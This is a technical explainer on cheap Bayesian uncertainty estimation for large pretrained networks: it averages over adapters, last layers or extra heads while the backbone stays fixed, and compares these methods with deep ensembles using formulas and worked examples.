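# Low-cost partial marginalization over the weights of large pretrained networks

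## What it means to average over only some of a network's weights

Partial marginalization estimates how uncertain a large neural network's predictions are without training the whole network many times. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers in the calculation that turns its input into its output, and a large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers usually keep the final setting of the weights and treat it as certain, although many other settings would have fit the examples about as well and would answer some new inputs differently. A Bayesian prediction averages over all the settings that the examples leave plausible, which statisticians call marginalization. Nobody can do this in full for billions of weights, so partial marginalization holds most of them fixed and averages over the rest.

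Which weights stay fixed follows from the way large networks come about. In pretraining, a developer trains the network on a huge general collection of data; a language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word or word fragment of ordinary text. In fine-tuning, the same developer or somebody else trains it further on a much smaller collection chosen for a particular job, such as answering multiple-choice questions. Most of the expense lies in pretraining. Fine-tuning can be cheap, because it need not touch most of the weights. One common economy is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A layer's weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training fits only a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices:

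h = W₀a + BAa

Here a is the layer's input and h is its output. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) uses a rank of 8, so B has eight columns and A has eight rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with nearly 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

The large pretrained part of the network is its backbone. The small part that varies can be a set of adapters, an output module (a head) that takes the backbone's final features as input, or a small add-on network. Yang and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods are also most useful in this small part. Fine-tuning data are scarce, and fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident, whereas large pretrained models already give fairly well-calibrated probabilities. Fine-tuning also takes so little computation that adding some is acceptable.

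### The full average and the partial one

Write w for all the weights together and D for the training data. A Bayesian begins with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the settings that seemed reasonable before any data came in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by p(D | w), the probability of the data under each setting, and rescales the result so that the total is one. This gives the posterior, p(w | D). The prediction of an answer y for a new input x is then

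p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Every setting of the weights contributes its prediction in proportion to its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that ordinary training fits the same formula if the posterior is replaced with a point estimate, a single spike at the trained weights, so that the average reduces to one network's prediction. This does no harm when the posterior is narrow or when all the plausible settings predict the same thing. They argue that modern networks rarely meet either condition, because many different settings are consistent with the data.

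Now split the weights into the backbone b and the small part s. The integral separates into an inner average over s and an outer average over b:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ [ ∫ p(y | x, b, s) p(s | b, D) ds ] p(b | D) db

Partial marginalization keeps the inner integral and drops the outer one. It sets b to b₀, the value that one pretraining run happened to produce:

p(y | x, b₀, D) = ∫ p(y | x, b₀, s) p(s | b₀, D) ds

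Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, call such a network partially stochastic because it has point estimates for some weights and a distribution over the others. For adapters, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, write the same integral with W₀ frozen and estimate it by drawing ten random settings of the adapter weights and averaging the ten predictions. Their notation doesn't show that the adapter posterior depends on W₀. This is harmless while the backbone stays fixed, but a correction BA that suits one frozen matrix need not suit a matrix from a different pretraining run.

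The partial formula gives the same answer as the full one if the data leave only one plausible backbone, or if all the plausible backbones give the same predictions once each is averaged over its own adapters. Neither condition holds by definition, and most of the argument over the low-compute methods is about how close one of them is to being true.

Partial marginalization drops the outer integral because of the network's size. Even a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, about the simplest there is, needs a matrix recording how each weight varies with every other. For a model with 7 billion weights, that matrix has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. The alternative is to pretrain several backbones separately.

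### Why separately trained networks became the yardstick

For networks small enough to train repeatedly, that alternative works very well. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the recipe that researchers now call a deep ensemble. Each member starts from different random weights and goes through the same training data in a different random order. The default is five members, and the ensemble's prediction is their plain average:

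p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wₘ)

with M the number of members and wₘ the weights of member m. The three researchers also tried giving each member its own random resample of the data, a standard trick with other kinds of model, and it made the results worse; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. On their benchmarks, the plain recipe did as well as the approximate Bayesian methods of the time or better, with hardly any change to ordinary training. Later comparisons mostly went the same way. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard".

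Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) offered one explanation in *Deep Ensembles*. The training error forms a landscape over all possible weights, with many separate low regions, or modes. Networks with different random starts ended up in different modes. Weights from different points in a single training run stayed in one mode and made similar predictions, often despite large differences between them. The popular Bayesian approximations concentrate on a single mode. Wilson and Izmailov concluded that, in approximating the Bayesian integral, another network from a mode already covered adds almost nothing to the average, while one from a new mode adds a good deal. They therefore regarded the deep ensemble, which its inventors had proposed as a non-Bayesian alternative, as a good approximation to the Bayesian average.

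An ensemble is still a rough sample from the posterior. All the members count equally, whatever the posterior probability of the region each one is in, and five is a tiny sample. Each member is also a single best fit, so the ensemble doesn't represent the spread of settings around it. The tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this drawback on a toy problem.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely a deep ensemble approximates the true posterior. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that draws from the true posterior if it runs for long enough, on a 20-layer image classifier and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. A single ordinary network chose the same top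 class as the sampler on 85.5% of test images, and a 50-member deep ensemble did so on 91.5%. One chain of the sampler agreed with the other two on 94.0%, which is roughly the highest agreement one could expect. The ensemble therefore closed most of the gap between a single network and the posterior.

In the same experiments, the ensemble was right 77.0% of the time on corrupted versions of the photographs and the Monte Carlo reference only 70.9%, so a closer match to the posterior does not always give better predictions. Deep ensembles are valued for how well they predict, and the claim that they follow Bayes' rule closely is separate and weaker. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that even the predictive advantage narrows once each member's probabilities are well calibrated, and that some researchers find much of the benefit can be had with less computation.

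### Two kinds of uncertainty and four measures

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when several outcomes are reasonable, as with the next word after "My favourite colour is", and further training would not settle which one comes. Epistemic uncertainty arises when a model lacks information that more data could supply, as when it spreads its probability over several cities after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", which has one right answer. Averaging over weights should reveal epistemic uncertainty, because weight settings that all fit the data can still give different predictions where there is little data.

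The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the choice of model and inputs. Suppose a network predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, but its inputs leave out a blood test that would settle the question. The outcome looks random. If the test is added, the network can learn to predict much of what looked random before. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat the split as a modelling convention.

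Two of the usual measures compare predictions with known answers. Negative log-likelihood adds up −log p over the test examples, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, an example adds 0.11 if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the true probabilities.

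Expected calibration error tests only whether stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |accuracy in bin k − average confidence in bin k|

where nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k and N the number overall. A bin of answers at 80% confidence, of which 70% are right, has a gap of ten points. The measure has a well-known hole, which Yang and colleagues mention: a useless model can score perfectly. On a four-choice test with the correct answers spread evenly, a model that always gives 25% to each option has an error of zero.

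The other two measures need no correct answers, so an operator can compute them on new inputs while the system is in use. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which two members choose different top answers, averaged over pairs of members. Mutual information uses the whole set of probabilities. Entropy, written H, is a number that is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even spread, and

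mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

If every member predicts 50%, the entropy of the average prediction equals the average member entropy, so the mutual information is zero. If half predict 99% and half predict 1%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each member has low entropy, so the mutual information is large. Many researchers use mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty and average member entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

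That reading fails when the members share an error. Suppose every member answers 50% because the training data omit some fact. The uncertainty is epistemic, since more data would remove it, yet the formula counts all of it as aleatoric. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the part of epistemic uncertainty that disagreement reveals "visible" and the rest "invisible". Even a full ensemble has some invisible uncertainty, for example from errors that all members make because they have the same limited size. Members with a common backbone have more in common, so they can share more errors.

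### Variance within a backbone and between backbones

For a yes-or-no question, there is a simple way to see how much the partial average leaves out. Let p be the probability of "yes" under a particular backbone and a particular setting of the small part. For each backbone b, let μ(b) be the average of p over the small part and v(b) its variance. Let m be the average of μ(b) over all backbones. Any single prediction's distance from the grand average has two pieces:

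p − m = (p − μ(b)) + (μ(b) − m)

Square both sides and average. The first piece squared gives the average of v(b), and the second gives the variance of μ(b). The cross term disappears, because for any fixed backbone the second piece is a constant while the first averages to zero. What remains is the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within a backbone + variance between backbone means

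An invented example shows how large this can be. The posterior consists of five equally probable backbones, each with many adapters. On one question, the probability of "yes" has a variance of 0.002 among the adapters on each backbone, and the adapter-averaged probabilities for the five backbones are as follows.

| Backbone | Average probability of "yes" | Squared distance from the overall average, 0.6 |
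|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The squared distances average 0.068. Adding the variance of 0.002 within each backbone gives a total variance of 0.070. A team with only one of these backbones that averages over its adapters finds a variance of 0.002, about 3% of the total. It reports 0.9 ± 0.045 with backbone A (0.045 is the square root of 0.002) and 0.2 ± 0.045 with backbone E, so the two reports contradict each other even though both look precise.

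Disagreement and mutual information follow the same pattern. Six of the ten pairs of backbones have predictions on opposite sides of 0.5, so the disagreement rate between backbones is 60%, while adapters on backbone A would almost never disagree. Mutual information, like variance, splits into a part about which backbone is right, here 0.22 bits, and a part about the small weights given the backbone, here roughly 0.01 bits.

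The answer is either yes or no, so with an average probability of 0.6 its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of that, 0.07 is the variance of p across weights. The other 0.17 is the aleatoric part, the randomness that, according to these networks, would remain if one knew which weights were right.

The 3% comes from an invented example. If the five averages had been 0.61, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the adapters would have accounted for nearly all the variance, and the partial average would have lost almost nothing. In real language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found far more spread between separate pretraining runs than between adapters on one checkpoint.

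### What sharing the backbone saves

Averaging over only some of the weights can save a lot of storage. A weight commonly takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB, and ten separate copies take 140 GB. Yang and colleagues count roughly 6 million adapter weights for a model of this size at rank 8. Ten such adapters take 0.12 GB, or about 14.1 GB with a single copy of the backbone.

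Training memory falls as well. The usual training software keeps two running averages for every weight it adjusts, so training takes about three times as much memory as loading the model. With a frozen backbone, it keeps those averages only for the adapter. Averaging over the adapter alone also requires just one pretraining run. A fine-tuning ensemble, in which several complete copies of one pretrained checkpoint are fine-tuned separately, also requires just one, but with ten members it still takes up 140 GB.

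Running time falls much less. An adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so ten adapter settings may need ten forward passes through all 7 billion weights, as ten separate models would. Methods that vary only the last layer need just one pass through the backbone, because its features are the same for every draw.

### Two questions that are easily confused

The inner integral captures how uncertain a prediction is given this backbone, while the outer one captures uncertainty about the backbone itself. Both are called epistemic uncertainty, and the field's vocabulary does little to distinguish them. In the comparisons by Yang and colleagues and by Samplawski and colleagues, "deep ensemble" means several adapters trained from different random seeds on one pretrained model. The method earned its reputation on networks that shared no training, and that reputation does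 not necessarily apply to members that share a backbone.

The two uncertainties also call for different remedies. If the adapters disagree, more fine-tuning examples of the right kind should reduce the disagreement. If the backbones disagree, more examples may help on similar inputs, but on other inputs each backbone's predictions still depend on its own pretraining. Someone with only one backbone cannot tell that another would have given a different prediction, and drawing more adapters does not reveal this. In the invented example, ten thousand draws on backbone A would estimate the 0.002 very precisely but give no information about the 0.068.

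## The case for putting uncertainty in the last layer

The simplest choice is to vary only the weights in the network's last layer. The backbone turns an input into a list of numerical features z, and the last layer outputs their weighted sum wᵀz, where w now stands for the last-layer weights only. This output is linear in w however complicated the backbone is, so long-established methods for Bayesian linear models can compute the average exactly or nearly so. An engineer can add this average to a network that someone else has already trained, and each prediction needs only one pass through the backbone.

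### Bayesian linear regression on fixed features

Take a network that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, set out the calculation. Each training answer tᵢ equals wᵀzᵢ plus random noise with variance σ². The prior makes the weights independent, each with mean zero and variance τ². Bayes' rule then gives a Gaussian posterior whose covariance Σ satisfies

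Σ⁻¹ = I/τ² + (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ)/σ²

where I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call Σ⁻¹ the precision. The prior supplies the same precision in every direction, and each training example adds some along the direction of its own features and none at right angles to it. The posterior mean is

ŵ = Σ(t₁z₁ + … + tₙzₙ)/σ²

For a new input with features z, the predicted output has mean ŵᵀz and epistemic variance zᵀΣz. Noise adds aleatoric variance σ² to a new observation.

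An invented example with two features shows how zᵀΣz behaves. Let σ² and τ² both be 1, and let all 50 training examples have the features (1, 1). The precision matrix has 51 on its diagonal and 50 off it, so Σ has 51/101 on the diagonal and −50/101 off it.

| Features of the new input | Variance zᵀΣz | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| (1, −1) | 2.00 | 1.41 |
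| (3, −3) | 18.00 | 4.24 |

The two features always appeared together, so the data fix the sum of their weights but carry no information about the difference. The variance at (1, −1) is still 2, as under the prior, and it grows with the square of the distance along that direction. Another 50 examples at (1, 1) would halve the first variance in the table and leave the third at 2, while one example at (1, −1) would cut the third to 0.67. The variance can therefore guide which examples to collect next.

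The formula for ŵ uses the training targets, but the formula for Σ doesn't. Given σ and τ, zᵀΣz measures how well the training inputs covered a direction in feature space, not how well the model fits there. A linear model that is badly wrong in a well-covered direction therefore still has a small variance.

In *CLAPS*, Kim, Choi and colleagues let the noise differ between examples, so noisier ones add less precision. They prove that the last-layer variance vanishes as precision grows in every direction. They also use this variance to set the width of prediction intervals, which gave a modest gain over the same network without the last-layer term.

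With d features and one output, Σ has d² entries. For 4,096 features that is 16.8 million numbers, far fewer than the 7 billion weights of a typical backbone. The total grows with the number of outputs, and a separate matrix for each of 100,000 possible next tokens would bring it to 1.7 trillion entries. The full calculation is therefore better suited to a score, a class label or a multiple-choice answer than to open-ended text. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix reduces the number of entries, but it discards the correlations between weights that the example above depends on.

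Calling the average over w exact also assumes that σ, τ and the features are right. It is common to train the network normally, freeze its features and then fit the two variances. Fiedler and Lucia instead fit the backbone and the variances together, maximising the probability of the training answers after averaging over w. Doing this directly would require inverting the precision matrix at every step, but they prove that treating ŵ as one more quantity to optimise leads to the same solution without the inversion. In their simulation, the resulting model gave the test data a higher probability than Bayesian regression on ordinary features did, though the method still finds only a single setting of the backbone's weights.

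### Classification with a Laplace approximation

For a yes-or-no question, the network's probability of "yes" is g(wᵀz), where g(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The posterior is no longer exactly Gaussian. With the features fixed it still has a single peak, unlike the posterior over the whole network, so a Gaussian around that peak is a reasonable stand-in. The Laplace approximation centres the Gaussian on the trained weights ŵ and sets its precision to the curvature of the training loss there:

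H = λI + p₁(1 − p₁)z₁z₁ᵀ + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)zₙzₙᵀ

Here λ is the precision of the prior, pᵢ is the trained network's probability of "yes" for example i, and the covariance is H⁻¹. The only change from regression is that p(1 − p) replaces 1/σ². An example with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and one that the network classifies with 99% confidence has a weight of about 0.01.

Write m = ŵᵀz for the trained output and v = zᵀH⁻¹z for its variance. The average prediction is then approximately

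p(yes) ≈ g( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

An output of 4 gives 98.2% confidence if its variance is zero, 95.2% if the variance is 2, and 80.3% if it is 18. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that adjusting confidence for variance in this way never moves a prediction across the 50% line, so it cannot change the network's accuracy. Combining separately trained networks often does raise accuracy, because they correct one another's mistakes.

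The correction takes little compute. In the same paper, an ordinary network took 1.2 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, and its last-layer Laplace version took 1.7 seconds, plus 23 seconds beforehand to fit the Gaussian. A Laplace approximation over all the layers took 151 seconds to classify the same images. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the last-layer version to already trained image generators with between 100 million and more than a billion weights. Such models can take weeks to train.

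With more than two classes, no equally simple formula exists, but you can draw many settings of the last layer and average their predictions, reusing the same features each time. In *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020) replaced 1,000 such draws with a direct formula that was about 400 times faster on average and separated familiar from unfamiliar images about as well. But with the formula, average confidence on familiar images fell from 76% to 59% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs.

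### Learning the spread during training

The Laplace approximation reads the spread off the curvature once training is over. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, learn it during training instead. They give the last layer a Gaussian distribution q with mean w̄ and covariance S, and adjust both. For regression on T examples, training maximises the average over the examples of

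log N(t; w̄ᵀz, σ²) − zᵀSz/(2σ²)

minus KL(q, prior)/T. The first term is the log-probability of the correct answer under the mean weights, so it rewards a good fit. The second penalises variance along the directions in which training examples lie. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the prior, and it keeps the variance near its prior value wherever no example pulls it down. With fixed features, the best q is exactly the posterior of the previous pages. For ordinary classification the training objective is a looser bound, so the result is only approximate.

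For regression, a formula gives the prediction after a single forward pass. An ordinary classifier still needs random sampling, but only of the last layer. An engineer can train the variational layer together with the backbone or add it to a frozen one.

Harrison and colleagues compared both options with other methods on CIFAR-100. The last column of the table shows the probability that a model is less confident about a random photograph of a house number than about a random CIFAR-100 image, where guessing would give 0.5. The training data contained no photographs of house numbers.

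| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | Recognising house numbers as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.941 | 0.799 |
| Last-layer Laplace, added afterwards | 80.4% | 0.210 | 1.048 | 0.834 |
| Variational last layer, added afterwards | 80.7% | 0.063 | 0.831 | 0.843 |
| Variational last layer, trained with the backbone | 80.7% | 0.040 | 0.913 | 0.849 |
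| Ensemble of networks | 82.5% | 0.041 | 0.674 | 0.812 |

The jointly trained variational layer matched the ensemble on calibration and was better at recognising house numbers, with a small fraction of the computation. The ensemble had much better accuracy and negative log-likelihood. Last-layer Laplace had cut the single network's calibration error from 0.028 to 0.010 on CIFAR-10 but roughly doubled it here, so it evidently cannot be relied on to improve calibration on a new dataset.

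The paper also includes a test on OPT-175B, a 2022 language model with 175 billion weights. The task was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The researchers trained only a small classifier on the model's final features, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 25,000 labelled reviews. With the smaller training sets, the variational layers had much lower negative log-likelihood and calibration error than an ordinary small network on the same features. The theory would predict the largest gain here, since a posterior is widest when labels are scarce.

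### Confidence far from the training data

Much of the trust in last-layer methods rests on a theorem by Kristiadi and colleagues about ReLU networks. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of such units is linear within each of many regions of the input space. If we multiply an input x by a growing number δ, δx eventually stays within one region, where the output changes linearly with δ. The network's confidence then climbs towards 100%, even though the input looks less and less like the training data.

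Averaging over the last layer stops the climb. The features grow in proportion to δ too, so the variance v grows with δ². In the fraction m/√(1 + πv/8), the top and the bottom then grow at the same rate and the ratio levels off. For a two-class ReLU network with any Gaussian distribution over its last layer, the theorem gives

limit of the confidence as δ → ∞ ≤ g( ‖ŵ‖ / √(πλₘᵢₙ/8) )

where ‖ŵ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λₘᵢₙ is the variance of the weights in the direction where it is smallest. The proof is short. The output m is at most ‖ŵ‖ times the length of z, the variance v is at least λₘᵢₙ times the square of that length, and the length cancels. No distribution over the earlier layers is necessary, and the three researchers conclude that being "a bit" Bayesian is enough.

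The bound guarantees a limit below 100%, but not necessarily far below. Since λₘᵢₙ corresponds to the direction that the data cover best, it shrinks as data accumulate. With ‖ŵ‖ = 1 and λₘᵢₙ = 0.01, the theorem only guarantees a confidence below about 99.99999%. In experiments, confidence fell further than the bound guarantees. On random noise images scaled up by 100, the average confidence of four two-class networks fell from 99% or more to between 51% and 68%. However, a ten-class network trained on handwritten digits, a case the theorem doesn't cover, remained 99.9% confident on scaled noise after the last-layer correction, while a Laplace approximation over all the layers reduced this to 56%. The researchers had also used noise images to choose the width of the prior, so noise was a favourable test.

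The theorem does not cover inputs near the training data, where most serious mistakes are likely to occur, so the evidence there is experimental. When Kristiadi and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers, the last-layer correction lowered its average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%. Most of this effect was a general lowering of confidence, since confidence on CIFAR-10 images also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%, and the chance of ranking a CIFAR-10 image above a house number rose only from 0.958 to 0.964.

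The theorem doesn't apply to language models. Their input is a sequence of word fragments, which can't be multiplied by 100, and their layers include operations other than linear maps and ReLU units. A misleading question in ordinary English also isn't far from the training data in the sense the theorem requires.

### The same mathematics in a reward model

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other, and then train the language model to earn high scores. The reward is often a linear function of the backbone's features, r = wᵀz, so it is a natural place for a Bayesian last layer. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability g(r(A) − r(B)), where g is the logistic function.

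Let uᵢ be the features of the preferred answer in pair i minus those of the rejected one. The probability of the recorded preference is then pᵢ = g(wᵀuᵢ), which is yes-or-no classification with u in place of z. The Laplace posterior is a Gaussian with mean ŵ, covariance H⁻¹ and

H = λI + p₁(1 − p₁)u₁u₁ᵀ + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)uₙuₙᵀ

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods for reward models, includes a Bayesian linear head. Under this method, the variance of the difference between two rewards is uᵀH⁻¹u, where u is the difference between the two answers' features.

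Because only differences enter H, comparisons provide no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value for both answers, such as one that depends only on the question. That weight keeps its full prior variance. For example, if it has a variance of 1, a second weight has a variance of 0.04, and the two answers have features (3, 1) and (3, 0), then each reward has a standard deviation of about 3, but their difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. *RewardUQ* puts an interval around each reward and compares the top of one with the bottom of the other. In this example, that would give a margin of error of about 6 for a difference whose standard deviation is 0.2. With a linear head, one can avoid this problem by computing the variance of the difference directly.

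*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the posterior to the training step that reinforces a language model's answers when their reward is above the batch average and discourages them when it is below. An answer's distance from the average is also linear in w, so the posterior gives that distance a standard deviation. If an answer scores 0.5 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.5, there is a 16% chance that it belongs below the average and that training is reinforcing an answer it should discourage. The paper presents this as the Bayesian counterpart of its own method, which guards against the worst head within a fixed distance of the trained one.

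Computing uncertainty for only the last layer is practical for routine use. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the head on a frozen language model has about 512 weights, so its covariance matrix has roughly 262,000 entries. The system uses the uncertainty to choose which pairs of answers to show people next.

All of this depends on the backbone's features. If a correct answer and a merely flattering one have the same features, their feature difference u is zero, so the variance uᵀH⁻¹u is also zero. The result is complete certainty that the two answers are equally good.

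### How the supporters answer the charge about features

Gillis and Trappenberg list two limits of last-layer Laplace: it describes a single mode, and it treats the features as certain. One response is to accept the second limit and train better features. Otherwise, the backbone may map an unfamiliar input to the same place as familiar ones, where zᵀΣz is small. Spectral-normalised Gaussian processes (SNGP) limit how much each layer can distort distances. If a layer adds a correction to its input, and the correction stretches distances by at most a factor c < 1, then two inputs keep at least a share 1 − c of their separation. A Bayesian output layer can then turn distance into uncertainty. Other methods measure the distance from an input's features to the centre of each class (DUQ), or estimate how densely the training features fill the region around it (DDU). Gillis and Trappenberg place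 DUQ and DDU in the top tier for recognising unfamiliar inputs, with the compute of a single network.

In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Harrison and colleagues, SNGP had a calibration error of 0.030, lower than the ensemble's, and scored 0.846 on house numbers. However, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because with c = 0.5, ten layers can still shrink a distance about a thousandfold. It also applies to distances between raw inputs, and two sentences that differ by one word can have opposite meanings. Above all, the constraint must be applied while the backbone is being trained, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a pretrained one.

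Fine-tuning offers a later chance to shape the features. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) trains low-rank adapters as ordinary point estimates and puts a variational layer on top, so the features adjust to the task while only the head is random. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) uses a similar design but argues that standard adapters undermine the last layer's uncertainty estimates, because their weight changes tend to have a low stable rank, meaning that a few directions account for nearly all of the change. It uses a different form of adapter that spreads the change over more directions. Although the paper supports last-layer methods, it concedes that the head's uncertainty is only as good as the features beneath it.

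An engineer can also add features without changing any prediction. In *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig attach extra units to a trained network and give them zero weight in the output. The Laplace variance still changes, because the zero weights are uncertain too. They train the extra units to keep uncertainty low on familiar data and raise it on a chosen set of outliers. An awkward implication is that two networks that compute the same function can have different Laplace uncertainties, so the variance partly reflects how an engineer built the network.

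A bolder response is that uncertainty in the features hardly matters. Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) tested this early on in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*. They applied four ways of generating varied predictions to a trained image classifier, first to the last layer only and then to the whole network. They scored each version with an error measure that is lower when mistakes are concentrated among the least confident predictions. On handwritten digits, the last-layer versions cut this error to between 44% and 52% of the single network's, and the whole-network versions cut it to between 29% and 40%. The last-layer versions thus achieved most, but not all, of the whole-network improvement.

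On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the order was reversed. The last-layer versions improved on the single network by only 1% or 2%, while the whole-network versions mostly did worse than it, by up to 18%. Brosse and colleagues suspect that on a hard task, small changes to a good set of features tend to spoil it. When Harrison and colleagues also put a distribution over the backbone, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.7% to 77.6%. They suggest that too strong a pull towards the prior may be the cause. Both results could mean that the features are nearly certain, or only that the available methods for varying them are crude.

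Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, removed much of that ambiguity. They replaced the trained network with its linear approximation,

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

where θ̂ is the trained setting of the weights and J(x) records how the output responds to a small change in each of them. The approximation is linear in θ, so the Bayesian treatment is the same whether θ includes every weight or only the last layer, and the comparison no longer pits a good approximation against a poor one. For networks with random weights, their theory found one situation in which the full version did better, when the training examples greatly outnumber the units in a layer. In experiments, that advantage disappeared after training. Across regression, image classification and language tasks, including some with the language model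 GPT-2, the last-layer version matched the full one at much lower cost and often came close to a deep ensemble.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. For small changes around one trained network, their evidence is the best available, although it comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by 2026 standards. Their conclusion as worded is broader than their test, because both versions start from the same θ̂ and describe only weights near it. Neither includes the features that a second pretraining run would have produced.

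## The case for several heads or an add-on network on one backbone

A Bayesian last layer derives its predictions from a probability distribution over weights. A group at DeepMind around Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy starts with the predictions instead. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) argue that an uncertainty method is good if its predictions lead to good decisions, whether or not it closely approximates the true posterior over weights. On this view, the random part can be a set of separate heads or a small extra network, trained by ordinary methods on a frozen backbone.

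### Predictions about several inputs together

Suppose two models predict two flips of the same coin, with each flip as a separate input. Model A treats the coin as fair, while Model B treats it as biased, landing on one side 90% of the time, with an even chance that the favoured side is heads. Both give heads a 50% probability on each flip, so testing single predictions cannot distinguish them. However, they assign different probabilities to the two results together, which are called joint predictions.

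| Two flips | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The 0.41 is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. After one flip lands heads, the probability that the next does too rises to 0.41/0.5 = 82% for B and stays at 50% for A. A's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, while part of B's is epistemic because more flips would remove that part.

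Joint log-loss is the negative log of the joint probability that a model gave to the results that occurred, so lower is better. On single flips, both models get 0.69 for either coin. On pairs, A always gets 1.39, while B averages 1.16 if the coin is a trick coin and 1.65 if it is fair. Mutual information measures only how much the members of an ensemble disagree, while joint log-loss also depends on how well that disagreement fits the observed results.

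Good joint predictions matter for decisions. Suppose a bet pays 1 if exactly one of two guesses is right, and suppose B's probabilities are the correct ones. Guessing "heads, tails" wins whenever the two flips match, which happens 82% of the time, and guessing "heads, heads" wins only 18% of the time. Under model A, every guess has a 50% chance, so someone relying on A might as well choose at random. Osband and Wen's group use a bet of this kind to prove that perfect single predictions can lead to decisions no better than random ones. They also state a guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a person who acts on a joint prediction loses, on average, at most

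√(2 × excess joint log-loss)

compared with the best possible choice, where the excess is measured against the correct joint prediction. In the coin example, A's excess is 0.22, which gives a bound of 0.67, and the actual loss is 0.32. The guarantee is empty once the excess reaches 0.5, which can easily happen when a decision depends on many labels.

To produce joint predictions, Osband and colleagues add a second input to the network, a random index z drawn from a fixed distribution. They call any such network an epistemic neural network. Its joint prediction is

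p(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over z of p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, z)

The predictions are linked because all the inputs within each product share the same z. In model B, z determines which side the coin favours. In a deep ensemble, z is the index of the ensemble member.

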